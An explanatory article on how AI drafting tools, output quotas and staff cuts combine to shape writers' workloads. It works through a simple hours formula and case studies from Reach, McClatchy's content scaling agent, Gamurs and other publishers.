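# Quotas, Staff Cuts and Job Lock in AI-Assisted Writing and Editing Work

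## How can a tool that saves time leave writers with more work?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material in response to instructions. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, newspaper publishers, marketing firms and other employers of writers have used it to draft, summarise and rewrite copy. Some have also cut staff during the same period and asked the people who remain to produce more. Employers usually introduce the software as a way to save time, but whether writers keep any of that time depends on how much the employer requires the team to publish and how many people it keeps to do the work.

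Reach, the British publisher of the *Mirror*, the *Express* and the *Liverpool Echo*, cut more than 700 jobs in 2023. Around the start of 2024 it began to introduce Guten, an in-house AI tool that rewrites a story from one Reach site so that another can run it. *Reach using AI to speed up ‘ripping’* (Maher, 2024) cites two Reach journalists who said their teams were instructed to produce five stories a day between them with the tool. One reporter said it could write an article in five minutes. A reporter on a local title said the copy then had to be reviewed and checked for fabricated quotes before the web page was built. Reach told staff that Guten would free up time spent on repetitive tasks and would not replace them. It did not answer questions about quotas. Nothing in Maher's account shows that AI caused the 2023 job cuts, but by early 2024 Reach had fewer staff, and some teams had a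 new daily quota.

An **output quota** is the number of pieces an employer expects a worker to produce in a set time, whether by written policy or informally. The five a day at Reach was a quota for a team. **Headcount** is the number of people a team or company employs. **Work intensity** is how much effort and how many tasks go into each working hour. It is separate from the number of hours worked, so a writer who leaves at five every day can still have a much harder job than a year ago. **Job quality** covers the features of a job that affect the worker's well-being, such as pay, hours, pace, control, security and use of skill. **Checking time** is the time a person spends verifying and correcting AI-drafted text. When a machine drafts an article in five minutes, checking may be most of the job.

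### Story quotas before generative AI

Editors were setting story quotas long before they had AI. In April 2016, after several rounds of buyouts at *The Denver Post*, the paper's news editor told reporters by email that each would have to produce at least one story a day, and some of them two. *At The Denver Post, it’s byline counts, union talks* (2016), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports that blog posts, news briefs and contributor credits all counted towards the total. The interim editor called the target a long-standing goal and said she had not considered disciplining anyone who missed it, but several reporters understood the policy differently. Kieran Nicholson, who chaired the newsroom union, thought the counts could be manageable as long as they did not degrade the journalism.

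Small papers had quotas too. CJR's *As newsrooms do more with less, can reporters keep up?* (2018) describes the *News-Graphic* in Georgetown, Kentucky, which had a newsroom of five and advertised for a reporter to write 8 to 10 pieces a week. Its editor had hated quotas as a young reporter but now defended them because the paper had pages to fill three days a week and because a quota weeded out people who thought one story a week was enough. A *Dallas Morning News* reporter publishing nearly three stories a day told CJR she loved the work, in part because her paper let reporters keep the stories they broke. Martha Waggoner, a reporter and union official who had interviewed journalists about page-view goals, mostly heard complaints that the goals required too many stories from newsrooms that had shrunk so much.

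The most extreme case dates from 1995, when the *Winston-Salem Journal* in North Carolina hired a productivity consultancy, DeWolff, Boberg & Associates, to help raise its profits. The consultants had reporters log every minute of their work for three weeks, then drew up a grid that set a time allowance for each type of story. Voice of San Diego (2009), quoting a 1996 article in the *American Journalism Review*, gives the allowance for a short front-page story as 0.9 hours, with 40 such stories in a week. Those stories would take 36 hours, leaving four hours of a 40-hour week for everything else a reporter does. A case study by Loomis (1999) gives a weekly total of exactly 13 stories of mixed lengths, so the figure of 40 probably applied to only one story type in the grid. Reporters ridiculed the scheme, and the managing editor dropped it in January 1996.

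About a tenth of the *Journal*'s news staff had left by the time the grid appeared. Most of the journalists who answered Loomis's survey (a small group, from a newsroom of 29) regarded the departures and the grid as unrelated. Their effects on workload are hard to separate, since a smaller staff with the same paper to fill has more stories per person even if nobody records the count. The combination was not unusual. Digiday's *Many publishers expect to boost content production despite cutbacks* (2019) reports a survey of 200 publishing executives, 41% of whom expected their content budgets to stay flat or fall that year. Of that group, 63% still planned to publish more.

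### The workload formula

The relation between staff, output and hours fits in one line:

**H = F + (Q/N) × t**

H is the hours each worker puts in per week. F is each worker's fixed hours, such as meetings and training, which don't depend on output. Q is the number of pieces the team produces per week, N is the number of workers, and t is the hours one piece takes, including checking. Q/N is each worker's share of the output, in effect a weekly quota.

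In an example with invented numbers, a team of ten writers produces 50 pieces a week. Each piece takes 6 hours, and each writer also has 10 hours of fixed work a week. Each writer therefore spends 30 hours on five pieces and works 40 hours in total. An AI tool then reduces the time per piece to 4 hours, and the employer cuts the team to five but keeps output at 50. Each remaining writer now spends 40 hours on ten pieces and works 50 hours in total, ten more than before, even though the tool saves as much time per piece as promised. If checking takes longer than planned and each piece needs 5 hours, the week rises to 60 hours.

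| Invented example | Pieces per week (Q) | Writers (N) | Hours per piece (t) | Hours per writer (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 10 | 6 | 40 |
| AI, nobody leaves | 50 | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| AI, team of seven | 50 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| AI, team of five | 50 | 5 | 4 | 50 |
| AI, team of five, more checking | 50 | 5 | 5 | 60 |

The team's 50 pieces used to take 300 hours of work and now take 200. But five people on a 40-hour week, each with 10 fixed hours, have only 150 hours for this work. That leaves the team 50 hours short.

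How far could the employer have cut without lengthening anyone's week? Write Q', N' and t' for the values after the change. Hours stay level if

F + (Q'/N') × t' = F + (Q/N) × t

The fixed hours are the same on both sides and drop out. Rearranging the rest gives the break-even rule:

**N'/N = (Q'/Q) × (t'/t)**

Headcount can fall in proportion to the time saved on each piece, provided output does not rise. In the example, output is unchanged and the time per piece falls from 6 hours to 4, so the work needs two-thirds of the original ten people, or about seven. Six would each work a little over 43 hours. If proper checking brings the time per piece to 5 hours, the break-even team is 8.3, and the employer needs nine people to stay within 40 hours. If the employer also wants 75 pieces a week instead of 50, then even at 4 hours a piece the total writing time is the same as before, and the employer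 cannot cut anyone.

The rule slightly understates each writer's workload after a staff cut, because it assumes that each person's fixed hours stay the same. Some of those hours go to duties the team shares, such as covering the weekend rota and training newcomers, and the remaining writers have to take on a larger share. Suppose these duties take up 4 of each writer's 10 fixed hours. If the team is halved, they take up 8, so each writer's fixed hours, F, rise to 14 and the 50-hour week becomes 54.

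The extra hours may also never appear on a timesheet. If the employer holds the five writers to 40 hours, each has 30 hours for ten pieces, or 3 hours for a piece that needs 4. Writers may make up the missing hour by checking less, skipping breaks or working unrecorded hours at home. The increase in workload then becomes an increase in work intensity. Tobitt's *Why Reach journalists are being asked to write up to eight articles* quotes a journalist who had worked to a target of eight stories in a shift from 7am to 3pm. The journalist had to write at least one story an hour and some days had no proper lunch break.

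### Why an employer may cut too far

An employer who knew t' exactly could apply the break-even rule and stop at seven. In practice t' is hard to know, and the easiest part of it to measure is the part where AI helps most. Suppose the original 6 hours consisted of 3 hours of reporting, 2.5 of drafting and half an hour of editing, and that AI cuts the drafting to half an hour. That saves 80% of the drafting time but only a third of the total, which falls to 4 hours. If checking the names, figures and quotations in the machine's draft takes another hour, the total saving shrinks to a sixth. A manager who planned from the drafting figure alone would conclude that two people could do the work of ten, when it would actually take nine.

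Reach told staff to think of Guten as a junior reporter whose copy needs checks by an experienced editor, and it called the review of AI rewrites crucial, especially for quotes, because of the legal risk. How long a review takes depends a good deal on who does it. For *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organisations how long their checks took. At the regional daily *Bergens Tidende*, AI writes a short version of each finished story, and the reporter who wrote the story checks it. The paper's development editor estimated that this check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, plus a minute or two for an editor, while a reporter takes three to five minutes to write the short version by hand. About one in ten of the AI versions needs a fix.

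Office workers report losing much more time to rework. Trattner cites a survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday, in which rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI saved. In the invented example, that would put a piece at 4.8 hours and the five-person team at 58 hours a week. All these figures are estimates or self-reports, and they concern very different documents. Trattner, whose research centre receives funding from the owner of *Bergens Tidende*, plausibly suggests that the gap exists because the reporter already knows what the right answer looks like, while the office worker often has to find out first.

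If that is right, the time each piece takes depends partly on headcount. People who leave take their knowledge of the subject with them, and the colleague who takes over their checking is slower at it. A Reach journalist who uses Guten on a sister title's story is already in that position, having never spoken to anyone quoted in it. When Reach later planned to reduce its editorial headcount by 186, Press Gazette carried a response in which a union asked how much human scrutiny AI-assisted stories would really get and how much work the remaining journalists would have.

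Targets can also rise after the tool arrives, once a manager sees someone working faster. In the earlier example of a team of ten at 4 hours a piece, before any cuts, a writer who finishes the usual five pieces works 30 hours a week. If she fills the other ten hours with more pieces, she produces seven and a half. Her manager, who never knew how long a piece took, now sees what she can produce and makes seven and a half the quota for next quarter. The team then produces 75 pieces, everyone is back at 40 hours, and all the time saved has gone into output. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it gives workers a reason to hide how much time a tool saves them.

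The ratchet does more damage when the person who sets the pace is unusually quick or has unusually easy material. If that person needs 4 hours a piece, they can produce ten in a 40-hour week, but colleagues who need 5 hours would have to work 50 to match them. Roush (2026), in *This Fortune journalist is cranking out content using AI*, reports a *Wall Street Journal* finding that Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at *Fortune* who uses AI to draft stories, produced more stories in six months than any colleague did in a year. In an interview for the Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*, Lichtenberg said the job involved "a lot of hyper-speed checking" between documents and admitted that his brain sometimes got tired. He had edited dozens of stories a day before AI existed, so he may be a poor guide to what an average writer can sustain.

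The business site Quartz, which laid off almost all its editorial team in 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Quartz has laid off most of its editorial staff*), is a more extreme example. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under a single byline on 8 October 2026, or one about every nine minutes over an eight-hour day. Most of the site's AI-assisted articles are rewrites of other sources, so the figure doesn't measure how long a reported story takes. A manager looking for a benchmark can find one in these speeds, but neither Roush nor Waugh reports that *Fortune*, Quartz or anyone else has held other writers to them.

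Managers also want volume for reasons unrelated to AI. In autumn 2024 the editor of Birmingham Live, a Reach site, told reporters who were not out on a job to file at least eight stories a shift. He explained that Facebook had once supplied half the site's traffic and now supplied about 5%. In an email that Tobitt obtained, Reach's editorial director for its regional sites reasoned that page views pay for the journalism, and that they equal the number of articles multiplied by the average views per article. Because that average depends heavily on Google and Facebook, the director argued, the number of articles is the only factor a publisher fully controls. An employer who thinks this way will tend to turn any fall in t into a rise in Q. The increase does not always last. After complaints from the newsroom, the Birmingham editor lowered the target to around five on a normal shift, with up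 to eight on live and weekend shifts.

Staff cuts also reduce slack, the spare capacity that lets a team absorb illness, holidays and bad weeks, but that looks like waste in a calculation of average hours. When one of the original ten writers was off sick, the other nine had to work 43.3 hours a week instead of 40 to keep output at 50. In the team of five with AI, one absence takes the others from 50 hours to 60. Even the seven-person team goes from 38.6 hours, just under the original 40, to 43.3 when someone is away. If each member is absent for five weeks a year, that could happen in 35 weeks out of 52. Real newsrooms have reached this size. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the *Idaho Statesman* had nine staff left after layoffs in September 2026.

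Slack also gives reporters time for work that proves useful much later. The metro editor at the Winston-Salem paper complained that the consultants never grasped this "creative downtime". A police brief might take 30 minutes or two hours, and some days of phone calls produce no story. A target based on the average time per piece doesn't allow for any of this.

### When the same formula gives shorter hours or better work

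In the second row of the table, the employer brings in AI and changes nothing else, and the writers' week falls from 40 hours to 30. The employer could give each writer the ten spare hours off, or it could keep the 40-hour week, hold output at 50, and let them spend those hours on better reporting.

Cleveland.com and its sister newspaper, the *Plain Dealer*, chose something close to the second course. The newsroom hired an "AI rewrite specialist", who uses a chatbot to turn reporters' notes into articles. The specialist and the reporters then check them. According to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), reporters there file the same number of stories a week as before and have gained an extra day for reporting in the field. In the formula, Q stayed the same and N rose by one. The editor, Chris Quinn, said the aim was not to cut staff or increase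 production. The estimate of a day saved comes from the editor who supervises the project, so it deserves some caution, though a reporter who uses the desk also told CJR that it works well. An earlier set of AI tools, which included software to scrape the web for material, had raised Q in the same newsroom. It ended up with more stories than it expected, and reporters were typing more than ever.

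Some publishers are lowering Q on purpose. Tobitt (2026), in *Hearst starts with 'why' as journalists asked to produce fewer articles*, reports that staff at the magazine publisher Hearst UK must now fill in a spreadsheet before they pitch an article, stating why they want to publish it and where its readers will come from. Its audience growth director said the company wanted to reject more articles so that people could focus on the successful ones. *The Times* of London has cut the number of articles it publishes by about 25% in two years and, by its internal figures, had four months in a row of record traffic growth in 2026. Both were responding to the loss of readers from Google, the same kind of pressure that led Reach to ask for more stories. In the invented team, a 25% cut in output without AI would shorten the week to 32.5 hours. The real saving would be smaller, since a publisher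 that runs fewer stories generally wants more work in each.

Employers can also cut output along with staff. After Gannett, the largest American newspaper chain, laid off staff in 2019, one of its executives told Digiday that its local papers had reduced their output by an average of 40%. If each piece took as long as before, a newsroom that cut output by 40% could lose four of every ten people without changing the hours of the other six.

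## What happened at the newspaper chain McClatchy?

McClatchy is a 169-year-old American company that runs 29 daily newspapers in 14 states, including the *Miami Herald*, *The Sacramento Bee* and *The Kansas City Star*. In 2026 it gave its newsrooms an AI tool that turns one story into several, told staff it needed more stories, and then laid off more than 90 unionised workers. The company rarely answers press questions. Most of what outsiders know comes from recordings and accounts of staff meetings that reached reporters. One of them, Mark Keierleber, covered McClatchy for the online outlet Straight Arrow and later wrote *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (2026) for Nieman Lab.

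### Automation and job cuts before 2026

McClatchy had automated some of its output for years. In 2021 it introduced a bot that wrote about home sales in Miami, and it later added one for hurricanes. In 2025 the *Miami Herald* hired an "AI-assisted reporter" to oversee machine-written material. But an employee told Mills Rodrigo in July 2026 that the reporter was by then just covering real estate.

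The company was also cutting staff before its main AI tool arrived. In November 2025 it closed its Washington bureau, eliminated its real-time news operation and cut dozens of jobs, according to *McClatchy's Machine Mindset* (Korach, 2026). The next month, union leaders joined a video call expecting a routine discussion of a new contract. Executives instead laid out plans for AI that went well beyond what most newsrooms were doing, and some union leaders came away thinking the company meant to replace journalists.

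Staff at *The News Tribune* in Tacoma, Washington, noticed that someone had republished one of the paper's light stories, about a dog in a motorcycle sidecar, with whole paragraphs subtly rewritten. Kristine Sherred, the paper's food reporter and a union officer, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) that it was a test and that nobody had told the newsroom. McClatchy had also named "AI champions" in its newsrooms to encourage colleagues to try the software. One of them, the Idaho investigative reporter Nicole Blanchard, said she had "not found a whole lot that's super useful".

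### What the content scaling agent does

The **content scaling agent (CSA)** is McClatchy's in-house tool for turning reporters' published stories into new versions for other audiences and formats. It runs on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. A few papers had it early in 2026, and the company extended it to more of them in March. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, which draws on screenshots of the tool, describes the process:

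1. An editor or reporter imports the web address of one or more stories from a McClatchy site.
2. The user picks up to five target audiences and a length between 200 and 1,500 words.
3. The tool writes the new versions in the newsroom's house style. It can also produce a bullet-point summary, a script for a short video, or an explainer of 400 to 800 words built around phrases that suit Google.
4. A person reviews the result before it goes online.

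On 9 April, for example, the *Miami Herald* ran a nearly 1,100-word story about a supermarket chain that might retire the scales its customers use to weigh themselves. Eight days later it published a 212-word bullet-point version. At the *Bee*, a story about a change in the city's school district might get a new headline and an angle for parents.

Unlike a tool that drafts articles, the CSA doesn't reduce the time it takes to report and write the original story. In the workload formula, it raises Q, the number of pieces, and each new piece has a small t, the time it takes to generate and check. At a staff meeting in March, an executive said the company was also experimenting with feeding reporters' notes into the tool to create articles, according to a *New York Times* report quoted on longform.social. That would cut the time needed for the original story as well.

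### The demand for more stories

At that meeting, on 17 March 2026, Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, presented the CSA as a way to find new audiences and said some of its versions had done better than the originals. "We need more stories and we need more inventory," he told staff. He also warned that "journalists who are defiant will fall behind". Several people familiar with the meeting described these remarks to TheWrap.

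No published account of McClatchy reports a per-person story quota of the kind that Reach's journalists described. Nelson asked for more stories in total but did not specify who would produce them. Individual editors may have set informal targets, but nobody has reported one.

McClatchy put pressure on individuals to use AI. It wrote AI use into job descriptions and performance reviews, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*, which draws on Keierleber's reporting for Straight Arrow. Nearly all of its advertisements for reporters asked for people who could "leverage AI tools" to find efficiencies, as TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* noted in April. A review that covers AI use gives a reporter a reason to produce more with the tool, even if no one sets a numerical quota. The strength of that incentive depends on how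 managers score AI use, which is not public. The pressure also varied by paper. At *The Charlotte Observer*, the union and newsroom leaders agreed that reporters could choose whether to use the CSA.

### The byline dispute

Staff at the *Bee* learned of the tool on 20 March, when they heard that editors had asked some of their colleagues to work on its output. A week later, 31 of the paper's 35 union members signed a letter to management. They invoked a contract clause that lets reporters withhold their **bylines** (the authors' names printed on articles) and said they would do so for anything the CSA produced. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter and the union's vice chair, told TheWrap that it was "kind of insulting they're asking us to be hacks". On 1 April, the executive editor confirmed that the *Bee* would leave reporters' names off these stories.

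McClatchy wanted reporters' names on CSA stories partly because of Google. Nelson said at the March meeting that a reporter's name showed "authority" to the search engine. Kathy Vetter, the chief of staff for local news, said at the same meeting that reporters would have to keep their bylines on these stories unless their contracts gave them the right to remove them. She said the company would still use the work of reporters who withheld their bylines, because "it belongs to us."

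The credit line therefore depended on each paper's union contract. The *Herald* labelled its versions as produced with AI "based on original work by" the reporter. The *Bee* named an editor. The *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania, which had no union at the time, credited "reporting by" the original author.

In mid-April the unions at the *Herald*, the *Bee* and the *Star* filed grievances, formal complaints that an employer has broken a union contract. They argued that McClatchy had introduced a major new technology without the advance notice their contracts required. Mills Rodrigo reports that the unions at the *Idaho Statesman* and the company's four papers in Washington State also filed grievances.

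### More text to check

Management argued that the tool saves time. A labour negotiator for McClatchy told the *Bee*'s union by email that it let journalists "spend more time on original reporting" instead of writing alternate versions by hand. Vetter called it faster and more accurate than reformatting a story manually.

Several journalists told Keierleber the opposite, that the CSA had added to their workloads because they had to check and correct its output on top of their existing duties. In Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?*, some who refused to use it also complained about the time it took to fix its errors. Lange told CapRadio (2026), Sacramento's public radio station, that editors had "strong-armed" reporters into editing stories based on their own work, and that the editors themselves would be "even more swamped than they are now". Under company policy, the reporters behind the original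 story review the CSA's version, which Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026) calls "a new layer of work".

The two sides may be comparing the tool with different things. An executive who thinks of the CSA as a faster way to reformat stories is assuming that reporters used to write the short versions by hand, in which case having a machine draft them saves time. But Nelson was asking for more stories, and a good share of those would be versions that nobody had written before, so even a quick check would be extra work.

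If a reporter writes five stories a week and an editor makes three versions of each, checking the 15 versions would add half an hour to the reporter's week at two minutes each, or two and a half hours at ten minutes each. The two-minute figure is close to the upper estimate from *Bergens Tidende*, but the versions there are short, while a CSA version can run to 1,500 words and take a new angle. Vetter said reporters in Wichita and Raleigh were "substantially reworking" some CSA drafts, to the point that they put their own bylines on the result.

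No one has published measurements of how long the work takes at McClatchy. The complaints come from union officers in the middle of a dispute and from employees who mostly spoke anonymously, while the claims of time saved come from the people promoting the tool. The journalists' account is still more specific. They identify a task and who does it, and their description fits the company's review policy. No executive has said how many hours the CSA freed for reporting or which reporters gained that time.

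### Warnings, a strike and a contract

On 26 May, journalists at the *Idaho Statesman* and the four Washington papers went on strike for a day. They had been negotiating with McClatchy for a year over issues including wages and the use of AI, according to OPB's *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations* (2026).

Around the same time, executives held a tense town hall open to all staff, and Straight Arrow obtained a recording. The executives told reluctant journalists to embrace AI-written articles or see their jobs disappear. They reported that revenue was down $34 million from the year before and that digital subscriptions had begun to fall. The company had also missed its targets for page views, and its sites were drawing fewer than 4 million new known users a month, compared with 15 million a year earlier.

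The chief executive, Tony Hunter, blamed Google, saying web traffic had dropped 40%. He attributed about half of the drop to new AI answer engines that people use instead of search, and half to the AI summaries Google puts above its links. McClatchy had filed an antitrust suit against Google's parent company in January over online advertising. If Hunter was right, AI was taking readers from the company's newsrooms before any of them used it, and the company then hoped to win those readers back by publishing more.

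The CSA wrote four of the company's five most-read articles in April. Keierleber thought such stories bring clicks without the loyalty that makes people subscribe. He cited a *Centre Daily Times* report on renovations at a military museum, which had already said the museum would not reopen until the following year. The tool turned it into a piece for people searching over the Memorial Day weekend, telling them the museum was still closed.

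In response to the charge that it was replacing reporters, McClatchy said it had 35 more reporter positions across its papers than a year earlier. The claim soon stopped being true, but it was compatible with the November 2025 cuts, since the company could close a national team and hire locally. It also matches what an executive later wrote about having protected local reporting.

About ten weeks before the September layoffs, the Idaho and Washington unions announced that members had ratified a three-year contract. The contract barred McClatchy from using AI to replace staff or reduce their hours, according to KNKX (2026), a public radio station in Washington State. In August, journalists at the *Centre Daily Times* unionised and also won AI protections.

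### The September layoffs

On 10 September 2026 McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised journalists and media workers at 17 publications, according to their union's statement, *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (The NewsGuild-CWA, 2026). The count excludes managers and anyone laid off at the company's 13 non-union papers, so the full total is higher. The statement puts the share at about 40% of the union's McClatchy members, but Noveck (2026), in *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close*, gives the union's figure as about 30%. With 90 people laid off, 40% would mean about 225 members and 30% would mean about 300.

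Sources agree that ten journalists at the *Idaho Statesman* lost their jobs but differ on how many worked there before. Mills Rodrigo reports that 10 of 18 reporters and three of the four editors lost their jobs, which left a staff of nine. Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* (2026) reports that 10 of 22 union members did. The union also represents photographers and columnists, so its total should be higher than the number of reporters. Earlier union figures support the total of 22, since the five Idaho and Washington papers had 52 members, 31 of them in Washington, which leaves 21 in Idaho. But losing ten of 22 members would leave 12, which does not fit with a staff of nine that includes an editor. Either a few more people had left by October, or one of the counts is wrong.

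In Miami, Noveck reports 32 job cuts, with 28 jobs lost and four positions frozen. The cuts included the entire writing staff of the Spanish-language *El Nuevo Herald*. The Columbia Journalism Review counts 25 job losses at its sister paper, the *Miami Herald*, or roughly a quarter of the newsroom. Those were 20 unionised journalists and five managers. The two counts of jobs lost may differ by three because they treat *El Nuevo Herald* differently.

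Some of the small papers lost an even larger share. The NewsGuild-CWA says the *Centre Daily Times* lost three of its five news reporters, and the *Bradenton Herald* in Florida was left with one editor and two reporters, half its former staff. The table shows how much more each remaining person would have to produce to keep the newsroom's total output the same.

| Newsroom | Who is counted | Before | After | Output per person, same total |
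|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Idaho Statesman* | Reporters | 18 | 8 | 2.25 times |
| *Centre Daily Times* | News reporters | 5 | 2 | 2.5 times |
| *Bradenton Herald* | Newsroom staff | 6 | 3 | 2 times |
| *Miami Herald* | Newsroom staff (approximate) | 100 | 75 | 1.33 times |

Nothing published so far shows that McClatchy maintained its output, or how many hours the remaining staff now work. Some coverage stopped. Tacoma no longer has a reporter dedicated to city hall, the county government or local schools. Michael Lycklama, a sports reporter who chairs the Idaho union, told Mills Rodrigo that the company had presented "no kind of plan or roadmap" for the paper.

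The CSA would allow a newsroom to cut staff and keep up its article count without asking the remaining reporters for twice as much reporting. If a paper with 18 reporters who each write five stories a week cuts to eight reporters, its output falls from 90 stories to 40, and it needs 50 machine-made versions to get back to 90. Checking them at ten minutes each would take each reporter about one extra hour a week. The 90 articles would then contain less than half as much original reporting as before. McClatchy as a whole does not seem to have gone that far. More than half of the articles in this example are machine-made, while the AI-detection company Originality.ai estimated that AI may have written up to 20% of the articles in McClatchy's papers in recent months. *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) repeats this estimate and warns that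 such detectors are imprecise.

### Why McClatchy said it made the cuts

In an internal memo explaining the layoffs, Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, wrote that the company had deliberately maintained its investment in local reporters for five years, believing this would strengthen its relationship with subscribers. It had measured the results, he wrote, and "the status quo no longer works". *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026) reported that management found consumer revenue had fallen 41% while spending on local news stayed flat. An anonymous person close to the decision told *The New York Times* that the layoffs were not about AI and cited "business performance in some areas".

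The Idaho union then sent McClatchy a formal request for information. In its reply, which Mills Rodrigo obtained, the company said that the layoffs were not due to an inability to pay wages. This is consistent with Farmer's memo, because a company that can pay its reporters may still decide that their work brings in too few subscribers. American employers have a legal reason to avoid saying they can't pay, because those that do so in contract talks may have to show the union their accounts.

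It is unclear whether AI caused the layoffs. The timing makes people suspect it did, and executives had warned that jobs depended on adopting the tool. But falling readership and revenue could explain the cuts on their own, and no document has surfaced in which McClatchy calculates that the CSA allows it to employ fewer people. Bryan Clark, an *Idaho Statesman* columnist who lost his job, said the union would go to arbitration if the company tried to fill the gap with AI.

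### Project Catalyst

Two months later, at a virtual town hall on 6 November, McClatchy executives told staff that local journalism no longer worked as a business model and that the company's survival depended on reinventing itself around AI. Paid digital subscribers had fallen 17% in a year and unique visitors 39%, according to the audio Keierleber obtained.

The plan is called Project Catalyst. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, described an "AI-native operating model" that would take "repeated tasks off of humans" and make AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, part of daily work across the company. He said it would automate core functions as well as minor ones and "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat". McClatchy already runs about a dozen AI tools, including some that forecast revenue or identify subscribers likely to cancel.

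The company is also launching four websites that mix AI-generated articles with sponsored content. The sites cover crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sports, and they rely on Trend Hunter, which McClatchy bought in 2024. Trend Hunter uses AI to spot consumer trends and also sells products, such as a $249 light-therapy cap for regrowing hair.

Dorsey's remark about cash suggests more financial strain than the company's answer to the Idaho union did. Joe Settineri, the chief financial officer, told the same meeting that debt payments consume much of McClatchy's profit, and compared them to a home loan: "we have to pay it down or you lose the house". A company in that position can meet its payroll and still have strong reasons to reduce it. It also can't easily let reporters keep whatever time a tool saves them.

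Executives said little about local news at the meeting. Sherred, whose paper had lost its city hall reporter, said she and her colleagues were left wondering "why we were even invited".

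## Where else have targets risen or teams shrunk as AI came in?

McClatchy told its newsrooms to produce more stories but, as far as anyone has reported, didn't set a number for each reporter. Some other employers have set a number, but hardly any have disclosed what they expected before, so it's usually unclear how much their expectations rose.

### Games websites

In June 2023, Gamurs Group, which owned games and pop-culture websites including Dot Esports and Destructoid, advertised for an "AI Editor" at its site Attack of the Fanboy. It expected the editor to produce 200 to 250 articles a week. According to Science Times (2023), the editor could use tools such as ChatGPT and would have help from a specialist in search engine optimisation, which means getting pages to rank well on Google.

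A 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, which allows 12 minutes for each of 200 articles or just under 10 for each of 250. In that time the editor also had to write the headline, add links, find images and make sure the text contained no factual errors or plagiarism, according to Film Stories' *Media firm posts*. Gamurs wanted basic articles that needed little specialist knowledge, but ten minutes still leaves very little time to check an AI draft against other sources.

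After the games journalist Tom Henderson tweeted about the advertisement, Gamurs marked it "Position Closed" and gave no reason. Nobody has reported that anyone took the job or worked at that rate, so the figure shows only what Gamurs thought it could ask for.

The company had cut staff three months earlier, in March 2023, but reports disagree on how many. Science Times, citing the trade site Esports Insider, reports a cut of roughly 40% of the workforce, while Film Stories reports 50 or more people out of about 170, or around 29%. The figures may differ because the first seems to include freelancers. GamesIndustry.biz's *Why do games media layoffs keep happening?* confirms that freelancers were also cut and received no severance pay.

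Riad Chikhani, the chief executive, apparently told staff by email that 35% of the company's content brought in less than 10% of its traffic. On those figures, a weak article drew, on average, at most about a fifth as many visits as one of the others. An article with few readers can still be profitable if it costs almost nothing to make, though low traffic would normally be a reason to publish less. Gamepur, another Gamurs site, paid freelancers $15 for a short news piece. At that rate, 200 pieces a week would cost $156,000 a year, and one editor with a chatbot would probably have been much cheaper.

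Gamurs kept shrinking. Former employees told the games site Aftermath that about 320 people had accounts on the company's internal chat system in late 2024 and about 260 in spring 2025, after layoffs in February, March and April. Many of those who remained were freelancers, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier count of 170.

In 2025 Gamurs also sold its site The Escapist to a buyer that turned out to be Clickout Media, according to The A.V. Club's *The Escapist, other games sites hit with mass layoffs*. Clickout describes itself as a PR and marketing agency, and its sites make money from links to online casinos. It also took over Videogamer, a British site more than 20 years old, and Esports Insider, the trade site that had reported the Gamurs cuts.

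Videogamer staff and freelancers told Waugh (2026, *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers*) that Clickout began loading its sites with AI-written casino stories in late 2025. In early 2026 the company froze budgets and told staff to reapply for new roles training AI "writers". Waugh reports that Clickout is believed to have fired up to 20 people across its games sites. Nobody has published the earlier team sizes, the number of training roles or any article target.

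The staff and freelancers spoke anonymously and said Clickout still owed them money. Clickout did not respond to Waugh. But some of the evidence is public. Two detection services flagged the photograph and biography of one new "writer" at Videogamer, Brian Merrygold, as AI-generated. Metacritic, a site that collects critics' scores, deleted a Merrygold review after people pointed out signs that AI had written it.

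### British regional newspapers

Reach, whose Guten tool rewrites stories from one of its sites for another, is better documented because several internal emails and staff figures have reached the trade press. According to Press Gazette, its average number of production and editorial staff fell by nearly 14%, from 2,994 in 2023 to 2,587 in 2024. In September 2025 it told more than 600 journalists that their jobs were at risk and proposed 321 redundancies and 135 new roles, a net cut of 186. Subtracting those 186 from the 2024 average leaves about 2,400 people, who would each have to produce about 25% more than in 2023 to keep Reach's total output the same. Reach may not want to maintain that total, though, since the reorganisation favours video and audio over text-only stories.

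Reach's output targets are harder to establish. The trade site HoldtheFrontPage reported that Reach had no individual targets, but the same article quoted the Birmingham editor's email about eight stories a shift. That email set an informal quota, which the editor soon lowered. Nobody has published how many stories reporters filed before the email. Rachel McGrath, a former online editor at Reach, wrote in *Reach race to publish more stories* (2024) that the race for more stories had pushed her to burnout.

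Reach was already setting traffic targets before it had its AI tool, Guten. In 2022, it expected some journalists to increase the page views on their stories by up to 70% by the end of the year. The increase depended on the size of the title and on the job, so a general reporter had to draw more readers than a court reporter.

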